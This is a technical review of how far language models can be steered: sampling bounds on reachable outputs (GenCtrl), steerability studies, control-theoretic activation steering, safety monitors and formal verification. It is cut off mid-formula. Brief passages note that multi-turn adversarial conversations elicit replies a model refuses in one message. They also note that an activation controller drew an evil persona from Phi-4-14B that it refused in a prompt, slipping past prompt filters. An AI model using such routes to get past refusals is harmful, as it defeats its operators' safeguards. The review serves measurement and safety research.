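A company that wants to know what its customers can get out of a chatbot could send the model a random sample of typical messages and record the replies. GenCtrl, a method that Cheng and colleagues at Apple published in January 2026, adds an error bound to this kind of estimate. It draws control inputs at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses, instead of searching for a prompt that produces a chosen target. It then records which outputs appear and bounds the chance that the sample has missed a reasonably common one. The method doesn't need weights, gradients or token probabilities, so it also works on commercial models that return only text.

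### From exact texts to bins

A random sample can't map out which exact texts are reachable. A chatbot might give thousands of different replies to the same kind of request, and a few hundred samples would miss most of them. GenCtrl therefore looks at a measured attribute of the reply, such as its length in characters or a classifier's score for formality. (A classifier that never gave extreme scores would make any model look limited, so Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that formality scores of 0 and 1 are attainable.)

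When an attribute is a continuous score, rather than one with a few possible values such as "even" and "odd", the experimenter chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and divides the scale into bins of that width. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a formality scale from 0 to 1 has $N = 10$ bins. The estimated reachable set then contains every value within $\gamma$ of a sampled score, so a reply that scores 0.32 adds everything from 0.22 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues call this coarse-grained reachability. Replies with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole scale, so full coverage means only that the model can get within 0.1 of any formality score.

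The guarantee also excludes rare bins, meaning those where the output for a random input lands with probability below $p$, a cutoff the experimenter sets. In the formality experiments, the basic input asked for a story that is X% formal, with X drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. If a model obeyed perfectly, its outputs would land in each of the ten bins 10% of the time. The cutoff was $p = 0.05$, so the guarantee excluded any bin reached less than half that often.

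### How many samples are enough

Let $\mathcal{R}_p$ be the set of bins with probability at least $p$ from a given starting state. The reachability theorem states that the estimate from $m$ independent samples contains all of $\mathcal{R}_p$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

One sample misses a bin of probability $p$ or more with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives the second term of the formula. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or the shape of the output distribution.

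With $N = 10$, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.95) \approx 103.3$, so 104 samples are enough. The probability that they all miss a given 5% bin is about 0.5%, so the probability of missing at least one of the ten bins is below 5%.

The formula allows for the worst case, in which many bins are right at the cutoff. To test it in practice, Cheng and colleagues collected 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, and treated the replies' formality scores as the true distribution. They then repeated the sampling procedure 200 times. The procedure met the guaranteed 95% confidence with 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough.

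Their worked example for a toxicity score contains an arithmetic error. For eight bins, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives a minimum of 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%. They also conclude that a toxicity range missing from the estimate is unreachable, but the theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that some bin in the range comes up less than once per thousand random inputs.

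### Keeping what every starting state can reach

The theorem covers only one imposed starting state. To estimate controllability, GenCtrl draws $k$ starting states at random, estimates the reachable set from each, and keeps only the values that appear in all $k$ sets.

Few outputs are reachable from every starting state, so Cheng and colleagues relax that requirement. Let $\mu(b)$ be the share of starting states from which bin $b$ has probability at least $p$. The $\alpha$-controllable set contains the bins with $\mu(b) \ge 1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, these are the bins reachable from at least 90% of starting states.

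The controllability theorem limits how many bins the intersection keeps by mistake. It adds up $\mu(b)$ over the wrongly kept bins and states that this total is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\delta_R$ is the permitted chance of error for each starting state's reachable set, and $\delta_C$ is the additional chance of error from testing only $k$ starting states. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the formula gives 56.9, which rounds up to 57 starting states. If fewer than 90% of starting states reach a bin, it should appear in all 57 sets with probability below $0.9^{57}$, or about 0.25%.

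### Why 95% confidence per state is not enough

It is tempting to combine the two results and take 104 samples from each of 57 states. But each of the 57 estimates then has a 5% chance of error, and the theorem needs all of them to be right at once. The chance of that is guaranteed to be only $0.95^{57}$, or about 5%. Each state therefore needs a much stricter level:

| Permitted error per state ($\delta_R$) | Samples per state | Total samples | Overall confidence |
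|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 135 | 7,695 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 225 | 12,825 | 94% |

The stricter level makes $\delta_R$ 50 times smaller but takes only 73% more samples, because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of $\delta_R$. The overall confidence can't exceed 95% in this table because $\delta_C$ stays at 0.05. Cheng and colleagues' software avoids this limit by taking the desired overall confidence and finding the combination of $\delta_C$ and $\delta_R$ that needs the fewest samples. For 95% overall confidence, the formulas allow 61 starting states with 203 samples each, or about 12,400 samples in total.

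### Bins that the intersection loses

When $\alpha$ is above zero, the intersection can drop bins that belong to the $\alpha$-controllable set. Cheng and colleagues incorrectly say that it always contains the whole set. If 95% of starting states can reach a bin, the bin belongs to the 0.1-controllable set, but it appears in all 57 sampled sets only about 5% of the time. For a bin to have an even chance of staying in the intersection, about 98.8% of starting states must be able to reach it.

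The paper's illustration has the same problem. It has four starting states and four sentence lengths, with each length reachable from exactly three of the states, and the paper correctly places all four lengths in the 0.25-controllable set. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ at 0.05, the formula for $k$ gives 21 random draws of a starting state. Each length would remain after all 21 intersections only about 0.24% of the time, so the algorithm would almost always discard all four.

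The bound on wrongly kept bins can also fail when a bin's probability is just below the cutoff $p$. Suppose half of the starting states give a bin a probability of 0.05 and the other half give it 0.04. By definition, only half of the states reach it, so it isn't in the 0.1-controllable set. But 180 samples will hit a 4% bin more than 99.9% of the time, and the bin remains after all 57 intersections in about 98% of experiments. The proof assumes that each sampled set contains only bins above the cutoff, but the reachability theorem guarantees only that it contains all of them. This matters little in practice, since the bin can still be reached from those states.

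A value's presence in the final set is therefore good evidence of control, but its absence is much weaker evidence against control. Reporting how many of the 57 states reached each bin would be more informative than reporting the intersection, and would need no extra samples.

### Controllability and calibration

A value is controllable if some input produces it. A model is calibrated if it produces the value requested. Suppose a model asked for a formality of $x$ always writes text with a formality of $1 - x$. Every formality is controllable, but the model is not calibrated, because someone who wants 0.8 has to ask for 0.2.

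Cheng and colleagues measure controllability by coverage, the share of the attribute's range that lies in the estimated controllable set. They measure calibration by comparing requests with results. Rank correlation measures whether higher requests give higher values, linear correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and mean absolute error measures how far the results are from the requests on average. The backwards model has full coverage and a linear correlation of −1.

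Real models can be controllable without being calibrated. When the researchers asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation, two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the whole range, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Someone could get any saturation by generating enough pictures, but not by asking for it. (The main text of the paper calls saturation uncontrollable, while the appendix reports this full coverage.)

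For text formality, coverage in the Qwen family improved with model size up to the largest model tested, which has 14 billion parameters, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. The largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 if requests and results were drawn independently and uniformly at random.

A model can also obey most requests without being controllable. The intersection excludes any value that can't be reached from even one of the sampled starting states, however well the model does from the others. SmolLM3-3B, for example, usually gave an even or odd number as requested but failed the controllability test.

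### A guarantee about one input distribution

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the chosen input distribution, starting states and readout. In the formality experiments, every opening input used the same template with a different number filled in. If a level of formality is missing from the estimate, this template rarely produces it, but another wording might produce it easily. When the researchers added five worked examples to the template, two models that had failed the controllability test passed it.

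The guarantee also doesn't cover rare prompts that an attacker finds by search, and lowering $p$ enough to include them is impractical. Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would require too many samples, but this doesn't help here because the number of samples depends almost entirely on $p$. With two bins and $\delta = 0.05$, detecting an unsafe region with a probability of one in a million takes about 3.7 million samples, and one in a trillion takes about 3.7 trillion.

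The number of bins matters more when the aim is to map an attribute in detail. With $p$ fixed at 0.05, going from 10 to 100 bins raises the requirement only from 104 samples to 149. This is misleadingly cheap, since at most 20 bins can each have a probability of 5%, so the guarantee ignores at least 80 of the 100. To cover bins that are all equally likely, $p$ has to be no larger than $1/N$:

| Attributes measured together, with ten bins each | Bins ($N$) | Cutoff $p = 1/N$ | Samples for one starting state |
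|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 51 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 757 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 9,899 |

Cheng and colleagues note that related attributes may need fewer bins than this. For example, if long replies are nearly always formal, few replies will fall in the bins for long, informal ones.

### Estimating rarer outputs

Probabilities of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ look the same under plain sampling, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes. Other methods use the sampling budget more efficiently. One approach in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Using a score for how close the model is to the event, it estimates the chance of reaching a moderate score, then the chance of reaching a higher score from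 there, and so on. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, which a modest sample can estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing. Its method periodically moves the sampling budget to the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Unlike GenCtrl, it needs access to the model's internal representations, which it uses to identify those replies.

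A third approach is to extrapolate from the queries sampled. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each sampled query produces an unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with sample size, so they could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is useful to a developer whose model passes a small trial and will then answer billions of queries. But like GenCtrl's guarantee, all of these estimates apply only to a specified distribution of queries or replies.

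### Measuring how well ordinary prompts work

Research on steerability asks how far ordinary prompting moves a model, without trying to map everything the model can do. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness. They put $k$ statements expressing the trait or its opposite in the system prompt, as principles for the model to follow, and then asked it yes-or-no questions. Their index for steering towards a trait is

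$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k,\hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+},\hat{p}^{-})},$$

where $p$ describes the model's behaviour without steering, $p_k$ its behaviour with $k$ statements, and $\hat{p}^{+}$ and $\hat{p}^{-}$ the two extremes. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

If we reduce the behaviour to the share of agreeable answers, the index is the change in that share. A model that goes from 80% agreeable to 95% scores 0.15, and it could have scored at most 0.20 because it started at 80%. A low index can therefore mean that the model is hard to steer or that it already behaves as requested. With one statement, Llama-3-8B-instruct averaged 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them, and part of this difference may reflect where the model started.

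For some models, adding statements weakened the steering. The index measures one way of prompting, with exactly $k$ statements, so this doesn't mean the reachable set shrank.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, also measure changes to attributes the user didn't ask to change. They score a text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treat the scores as the coordinates of a point. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model's version scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. The steering error is the distance between this version and the request, about 0.32. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change of 0.4, which is 0.25. The side effect is the unrequested 0.3 change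 in formality divided by the total distance the text moved, about 0.71.

Side effects this large are typical. For Llama3.3-70B, the median side effect was 0.718, and the median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for results chosen at random. The model tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. An estimate of the reachable set would show this only if it covered formality as well as difficulty, which would require more bins.

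More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration, but the side effects remained large. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the request worked better. With only four versions, Llama3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than that of any model Chang and colleagues tested with a single version. The model could therefore produce better rewrites, but it seldom did so from a single request.

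Prompting looks more dependable in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) than in GenCtrl. The paper tested goals at three levels of detail, from a general aim such as sounding enthusiastic to an exact requirement such as using the word "hooray". A judge model rated how well the replies met the goal, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. For Gemma-2-9B, prompting averaged about 3 out of 4 at every level, while the simplest methods of steering with added internal vectors fell to almost zero when the goal was exact wording. These results don't contradict GenCtrl's less consistent ones, because a model can have a high average and still fail from a few starting states. Including a given word is also easier than matching a number on a formality scale.

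A high steering error can mean that the requested output is unreachable or that the user's prompts failed to produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, distinguish these explanations by taking each goal from the model's own output. They had language models rewrite news headlines in a particular style, then gave people five attempts to make the same model reproduce the result. Participants could use words from the original headline but not from the goal, so they couldn't ask the model to copy it. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the resulting headlines, even though the model had already written each goal. They preferred the last attempt to the first only about half the time, so revising the prompt didn't reliably help.

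## Steering over several turns compared with a single prompt

The people who tried to reproduce headlines could see each result before writing their next prompt, but seeing the results hardly helped them. They were using what control engineers call closed-loop control, or feedback, in which the controller chooses each input after seeing the latest output. In open-loop control, the controller fixes every input in advance, like someone who sends a single prompt or a prepared list of messages.

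### What feedback can add

If decoding is greedy and the controller knows the model, feedback does not enlarge the reachable set. Suppose a user reaches a target over several turns by reading each reply before writing the next message. Anyone with the same model can simulate that conversation in advance, record the user's messages, and send them in the same order without reading the replies. The model will give the same replies and reach the same target.

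The prepared list works only from one starting text. A company that writes one instruction for all its customers doesn't know the starting text, so feedback can help even if the model is deterministic. A program that reads each customer's message before adding an instruction can choose a different instruction for each customer. The company then needs only $\forall x_0\ \exists u$ to hold, meaning that for every starting text some instruction works. This is the easier of the two statements compared earlier.

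Feedback also helps a controller who doesn't know the model, because each reply shows how the model responds to a particular input. GCG uses feedback while searching for a prompt, but the prompt it finds is then used in an open loop, without further feedback.

With random decoding, feedback can make a target much more likely. Suppose a user wants a model to draft a letter, shorten it to 100 words and translate the result, and each step succeeds with probability 0.7. Three turns are enough only if every step works the first time, which has a probability of $0.7^3$, or 34%. With five turns, the user can repeat any step that fails, and needs at least three successes in five attempts:

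$$\binom{5}{3} 0.7^3\, 0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4} 0.7^4\, 0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84.$$

Part of this gain comes from having more turns and doesn't depend on feedback. A user who must plan all five requests in advance does best by requesting two of the three steps twice and the third once. If repeating a finished step does no harm, this plan succeeds with probability $0.91^2 \times 0.7$.

| Plan | Chance of finishing all three steps |
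|---|---|
| Three turns | 34% |
| Five turns, planned in advance | 58% |
| Five turns, repeating whatever failed | 84% |

If an output must have a probability of at least 0.8 to count as reachable, the finished letter is reachable only with feedback. The calculation assumes that a failure doesn't affect the next attempt. In a real conversation, the failed reply stays in the context, where it might help the model correct its mistake or lead the model to repeat it.

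### Why a conversation differs from one long message

Soatto and colleagues modelled each turn as a single token, but Cheng and colleagues' framework allows a reply to depend on every earlier message and reply. A user who can send five messages of ten tokens has as many possible inputs as a user who can send one message of 50 tokens. The counting bound is therefore the same for both, but the two users put the model in different states.

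Chat software marks which parts of the context came from the user and which came from the model. If a user types an imaginary conversation into one message, the model receives all of it as the user's text. A single message may therefore be unable to imitate a real conversation, where the model's replies are marked as its own, and some outputs may be reachable only through a conversation. Others may be reachable only through one long message, because splitting it would put the model's replies between the parts.

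A developer whose software can write the model's earlier replies doesn't have this limitation, because they can create the whole conversation in one step, including replies the model would never have given.

Researchers have found that an adversarial conversation of several turns can produce replies that a model refuses to give to a single message.

### Asking for a level of formality

Cheng and colleagues ran their formality tests as five-turn conversations with three small models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting states. The first request asked for a story with a given percentage of formality, and a classifier scored the reply. The next message told the model whether its story was too formal or too informal, gave the requested and measured percentages, and asked it to try again. The main experiments used greedy decoding,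 and random decoding led to broadly the same conclusions.

Without worked examples in the first request, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns. The set of formality levels they could reach from nearly every starting state grew during the conversation, but all three tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

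For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them. SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite pattern.

Accurate feedback didn't always bring the models closer to their targets. They often overshot, and this was more visible with examples. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31% formality. Its first four replies scored between 99.62% and 99.72%, and after each one the user said the answer was too formal. The fifth reply was identical to the second. All these replies count as successes in the coverage test, which allows an error of ten percentage points.

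Two other sample conversations went better. A request for 25.65% first produced a score of 12.27%, then 25.24%. A request for 76.19% produced 64.04%, then 76.31%. In both cases, Qwen3-4B started from the example closest to the requested level and changed a few words after the feedback. Examples may have helped so much because they gave the model sentences that needed only small changes.

The experiment tests only one simple way of using feedback. A fixed template determines every user message after the first request, so the controller chooses only the percentage in that request. A person who saw Qwen3-4B overshoot four times could ask for 85% instead, or supply a slightly less formal sentence to imitate. Five freely chosen messages may therefore be able to reach a much larger set of outputs than the one measured.

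The starting texts also made the task easier than it might be with other texts, because they had nothing to do with formality. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that models need longer conversations when the existing text conflicts with the request.

Success on formality didn't predict success on other tasks. When the target was an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range with five examples and five turns, compared with 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 61% for Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. But when the task was to produce an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable and Gemma3-4B was not.

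### Larger models cover more but still miss

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without giving them examples. The largest model covered more of the formality scale than the others but still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. That error is smaller than random replies would produce, but a model that ignored the request and always wrote with a formality of 0.5 would average exactly 0.25 if the requests were spread evenly over the scale. The largest model's wide coverage shows that it wasn't doing this, but its replies were no closer to the requests on average than that model's would be.

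Qwen3-4B had a median error of only 0.09 with five examples and five turns, so examples may matter more than size here. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from feedback, because the paper describes the conversations in the size comparison as five turns long in the text but one turn long in the figure caption.

### Why single tokens look easier to control

These results seem to conflict with the Wikitext experiments, in which Bhargava and colleagues forced the true next word in about 97% of cases and a random token in 46%.

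The difference comes mainly from how the two groups chose their inputs. Bhargava and colleagues searched for a separate prompt for each pair of starting text and target, while Cheng and colleagues filled numbers into one template. Any of these chat models would presumably give a very informal reply if asked to repeat a very informal sentence, so low formality can be reachable even when the template fails to produce it.

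The two tests also define success differently. A token counts as reached if it comes first in the output, whatever follows. Formality depends on the whole reply, and forcing the first word leaves most of it undetermined.

The two results also treat starting states differently. The single-token result averages over many pairs, while the controllability test counts only values that appear from every sampled starting state. A token that a search can force from 46% of starting texts would almost certainly be missing from at least one of the 57 sets in the earlier example, so most random tokens would be uncontrollable by that test as well. Both results can therefore be correct, because well-chosen prompts can reach many outputs even though an ordinary request doesn't reliably reach the one the user wants.

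### Feedback between layers

An operator who runs the model can correct it partway through a reply. While the model processes a token, software can read its internal vectors, called activations, and add a correction to the residual stream. Several research groups have borrowed methods for this from control engineering.

A common way to steer a model is to collect activations from two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtract one set's average from the other's. Adding the difference to the model's activations moves them towards the desired set. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that this is proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the remaining error. The model's layers serve as the time steps.

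Proportional control can leave a permanent error. Suppose each correction removes half of the error, and each layer then adds 0.2. The error settles at 0.4, because each correction reduces it to 0.2 and the next layer adds 0.2 back. A stronger correction leaves a smaller error but makes the system more likely to oscillate.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, which adds an integral term and a derivative term to proportional control. The integral term grows with the sum of past errors, so it keeps changing the correction until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and limits overshoot. They tested this on a randomly initialized 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Proportional control left a constant error. Adding the integral term removed that error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

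The result about permanent error assumes that the disturbance settles to a constant value. Real models have only a few dozen layers, and each computes something different, so this assumption may be a poor approximation.

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) raise a more basic objection to PID steering. It computes its corrections in advance from average activations, so it is effectively open-loop when the model answers a new prompt. Like a prepared list of messages, the corrections may not suit a different starting text.

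Their own method measures the activation at each layer for each new token. Let $v_k$ be a direction in layer $k$ that represents a feature such as harmless language, $z_k$ the current activation, and $\beta_k^*$ the desired strength of the feature. The correction is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\, K_k v_k.$$

If the feature already has the desired strength, the bracket is zero and the method changes nothing. Otherwise the correction grows with the error. The matrix $K_k$ comes from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that balances the size of the errors against the size of the corrections. The LQR uses a linear approximation of each layer, so it accounts for how a correction at one layer will affect later layers.

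Skifstad and colleagues measured how often models continued 1,000 prompts with toxic text, and repeated this five times. "Fixed vector" in the table means adding the same vector whatever the current activation is.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | PID computed in advance | PID with live feedback | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 1.10% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.56% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
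| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.16% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% |

Live feedback hardly improved PID steering on Gemma and Llama but improved it a lot on Qwen, where precomputed corrections did not help. The live and precomputed versions also used different targets, so feedback may not explain the whole difference between them.

The fixed vector reduced toxicity on Qwen almost as much as LQR, but it did much more damage. Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 79% to 61% with the fixed vector and stayed at about 79% with LQR. A controller that corrects only what is wrong can leave more of the model's normal behaviour intact. LQR had costs in other tests, however. When Skifstad and colleagues used it to make Qwen's answers more truthful, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53% to 76%, but the knowledge score fell to 72%. (For precomputed PID steering, they report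 identical truthfulness results on Gemma and Llama, down to the margins of error, which is probably a copying mistake.)

They also prove a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference path. The bound depends on how strongly each layer curves away from its linear approximation, which they estimated by taking the largest value in a sample. It held in all ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but it could fail for an unusual prompt that produces a larger value than any in the sample. The method reuses the same linear approximations for every prompt, which introduces some error in the middle layers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, approximations made at different inputs scored about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle ones.

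### Keeping activations in an allowed region

A bound on activations would be more useful if it kept them inside a region that corresponds to acceptable text. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear probe at each layer to predict an attribute such as toxicity from the activation. The allowed region contains every activation whose predicted score is in a range the operator chooses. If an activation is outside the region, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it inside.

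This change has a simple formula. If the probe's score is $w \cdot x$ and the highest acceptable score is $c$, an activation $x$ with a higher score needs the correction

$$\theta = \frac{c - w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, $x = (2, 1)$ and $c = 5$. The score is 10, so the correction is $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The new activation is $(1.4, 0.2)$, and its score is 5.

Cheng and Amo Alonso use "control" only for methods with such a guarantee, and call methods that only push the model in a direction "steering". Their guarantee covers the activations at the layers where the controller acts. It doesn't cover the text unless the probe correctly predicts what the activations will lead to, and they acknowledge that extending it to text requires rigid assumptions, including that the model represents the attribute linearly. If a model can also express toxicity in a way the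 probe doesn't detect, every activation could be in the allowed region while the model writes something toxic.

In experiments on toxicity, sentiment, and the choice between English and Spanish, the method changed the output in the intended direction and maintained text quality. Skifstad and colleagues object that it corrects each layer separately, without anticipating the effect on later layers, so its corrections can be larger than necessary.

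### Predicting unsafe text before it appears

Control engineers also use reachability in reverse. They choose a set of failures and ask which states lead to one. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal apply this to offensive language. They use a classifier that gives the probability $c$ that a text is offensive, and define a safety margin $\ell = 0.5 - c$. The value of an activation $z_t$ is the lowest margin at any point from there to the end of the reply:

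$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\, \ell(z_\tau).$$

If the classifier's probabilities over the next four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the margins are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2. The value at the first token is the lowest of these, −0.2, so it is negative two tokens before the problem appears. The future margins are unknown while the model is writing, so Karnik and Bansal train a small network to predict the value from the current activation. When the prediction falls below a threshold, their software tries random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Otherwise it makes no change.

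They calculate the value for a model that nobody is steering, so a negative value means only that the reply will become offensive if nobody intervenes. It doesn't mean that a harmful reply is inevitable, as they say it does.

On Llama2-7b, the more cautious version of the monitor flagged 98% of offensive replies but also 25% of inoffensive ones. If 14% of replies are offensive, roughly the rate measured for this model on one set of prompts, about six out of ten warnings are false alarms. That may be acceptable when a warning triggers a small correction, but less so when it stops the reply.

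The paper states that the monitor gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average, but the figures behind this seem to measure the position of the first flagged token, which averaged between 7 and 12 depending on the model. The amount of warning also depends on where the insult appears, so a flag at the tenth token gives 20 tokens of warning if the insult is at the thirtieth, but only one if it is at the eleventh.

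Karnik and Bansal then tested steering on prompts that had led to offensive replies. It made 85% of the replies inoffensive for Qwen2-1.5B, 73% for Llama2-7b, 69% for Ministral-8B, 67% for gpt-oss-20b and 54% for Falcon-7B. They scored the replies with the same classifier that defined safety during training, so these results may overstate how many replies a person would accept. Some steered replies avoided offence by making little sense, such as one with a line about imagining being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

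The method assumes greedy decoding. It also reduces the state to one fixed-size vector, taken from the latest token at layer 20, which may leave out parts of the context that affect later text. The classifier detects only offensive language, so it would probably not flag dangerous instructions written in polite language.

### Instructions that fade over a conversation

A prompt that works at first may stop working later in the conversation. *DIAL* (2026) measures this by testing whether a model keeps working a given concept, such as superhero stories, into its answers. Each conversation had ten unrelated requests, and two judge models scored from 0 to 2 how strongly each answer expressed the concept. The researchers compared prompting with their own activation controller, a small network that reads a written instruction and corrects the model's activations at every token.

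| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Activation controller only | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in every message | not given | not given | 1.27 |
| Instruction in every message, plus controller | not given | not given | 1.62 |

Without any instruction or steering, the score was 0.16, so by the tenth turn the original instruction had almost no effect. *DIAL* attributes this to a decline in the model's attention to an instruction as the conversation grows. That explanation fits the earlier attention formula, in which more imposed text leaves the prompt a smaller share of attention.

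But the score fell by more than half between the first and second turns, when the conversation was still short. The instruction was part of the first user message, and the model may have applied it only to the first request. An instruction in a system prompt, which usually applies to the whole conversation, might last longer, but the experiment didn't test this.

Repeating the instruction in every message kept most of its effect. Repetition requires several inputs but no feedback, since the user can plan it in advance. A company's software could do the same by adding its standing instructions to each customer message.

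Correcting activations at every token slowed the fading but didn't prevent it, possibly because the researchers had trained the controller only on single requests. When they added earlier, unrelated turns to half of the training examples, performance stayed high through all ten turns. This version's overall score, which also covers fluency and whether the model answered the request, was between 1.33 and 1.49 at every turn, while the original controller's was 0.75 at the tenth.

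*DIAL* also found a case in which activations gave more control than an instruction in the prompt. When instructed in the prompt to adopt an evil persona, Phi-4-14B refused and scored 0 out of 100 for expressing it. When the controller received the instruction instead, the score rose to 24.4. A filter that checks only prompts would miss this instruction, so the paper recommends checking the text given to the controller, limiting who can change its settings, and filtering the output.

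## Enclosing every possible output for certification

Correcting a model's activations can make an unwanted output rarer, but it doesn't prove that no prompt produces it. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It starts with a set that contains every permitted input, computes a set that contains everything the first layer can produce from those inputs, and repeats this for each later layer. The final set is an outer estimate of the reachable outputs. If it doesn't overlap the forbidden region, no permitted input produces a forbidden output. Unlike a sampling guarantee, this result covers every input in the starting set, however rare.

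Suppose the model must never choose "Tuesday" as its next token. With $h$ for the final vector and $w$ for the output vectors of the tokens, it is enough to show that

$$(w_{\text{hill}} - w_{\text{Tuesday}}) \cdot h > 0$$

for every $h$ in the final set, because "hill" then always scores higher. Unlike the single-layer theorem, this excludes every final vector that leads to "Tuesday" at once.

If the final set overlaps the forbidden region, the overlap may be a false alarm. The verifier can then split the input set and check each piece separately, which gives tighter results. But halving the range of every entry in a 768-entry vector gives $2^{768}$ pieces, or about $10^{231}$.

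### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest kind of set is a box, which has one interval for each entry of the vector. A linear map $x \to Ax + b$ sends a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$ into a box with centre $Ac + b$ and half-widths $|A|r$, where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. No smaller box contains all the results, but a box can't represent relations between entries.

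These relations matter in the residual stream because each update depends on the vector it is added to. For example, if $x$ lies between 1 and 3 and the update is $-0.5x$, the sum is $0.5x$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic instead adds $[1, 3]$ to $[-1.5, -0.5]$ and gets $[-0.5, 2.5]$, which is three times as wide.

A zonotope keeps track of what different quantities have in common. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators:

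$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

In the example, $x = 2 + \beta$ and the update is $-1 - 0.5\beta$. Their sum is $1 + 0.5\beta$, which gives exactly the true range. A linear map acts on the centre and on each generator separately, so it loses no precision. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), zonotopes came from the analysis of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, and researchers first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

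Activation functions do lose precision. The graph of ReLU, for example, has a bend at zero that a zonotope can't follow. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built a verifier that handles ReLU and two smooth activation functions, and whose proofs remain valid despite the rounding errors of real computers. The usual approach is to replace the function with a straight line and add a new generator for the error. If $x = 1 + 2\beta$, so that $x$ lies between $-1$ and 3, the line $0.75x + 0.375$ is never more than 0.375 away from ReLU. The output therefore lies in

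$$1.125 + 1.5\beta + 0.375\gamma,$$

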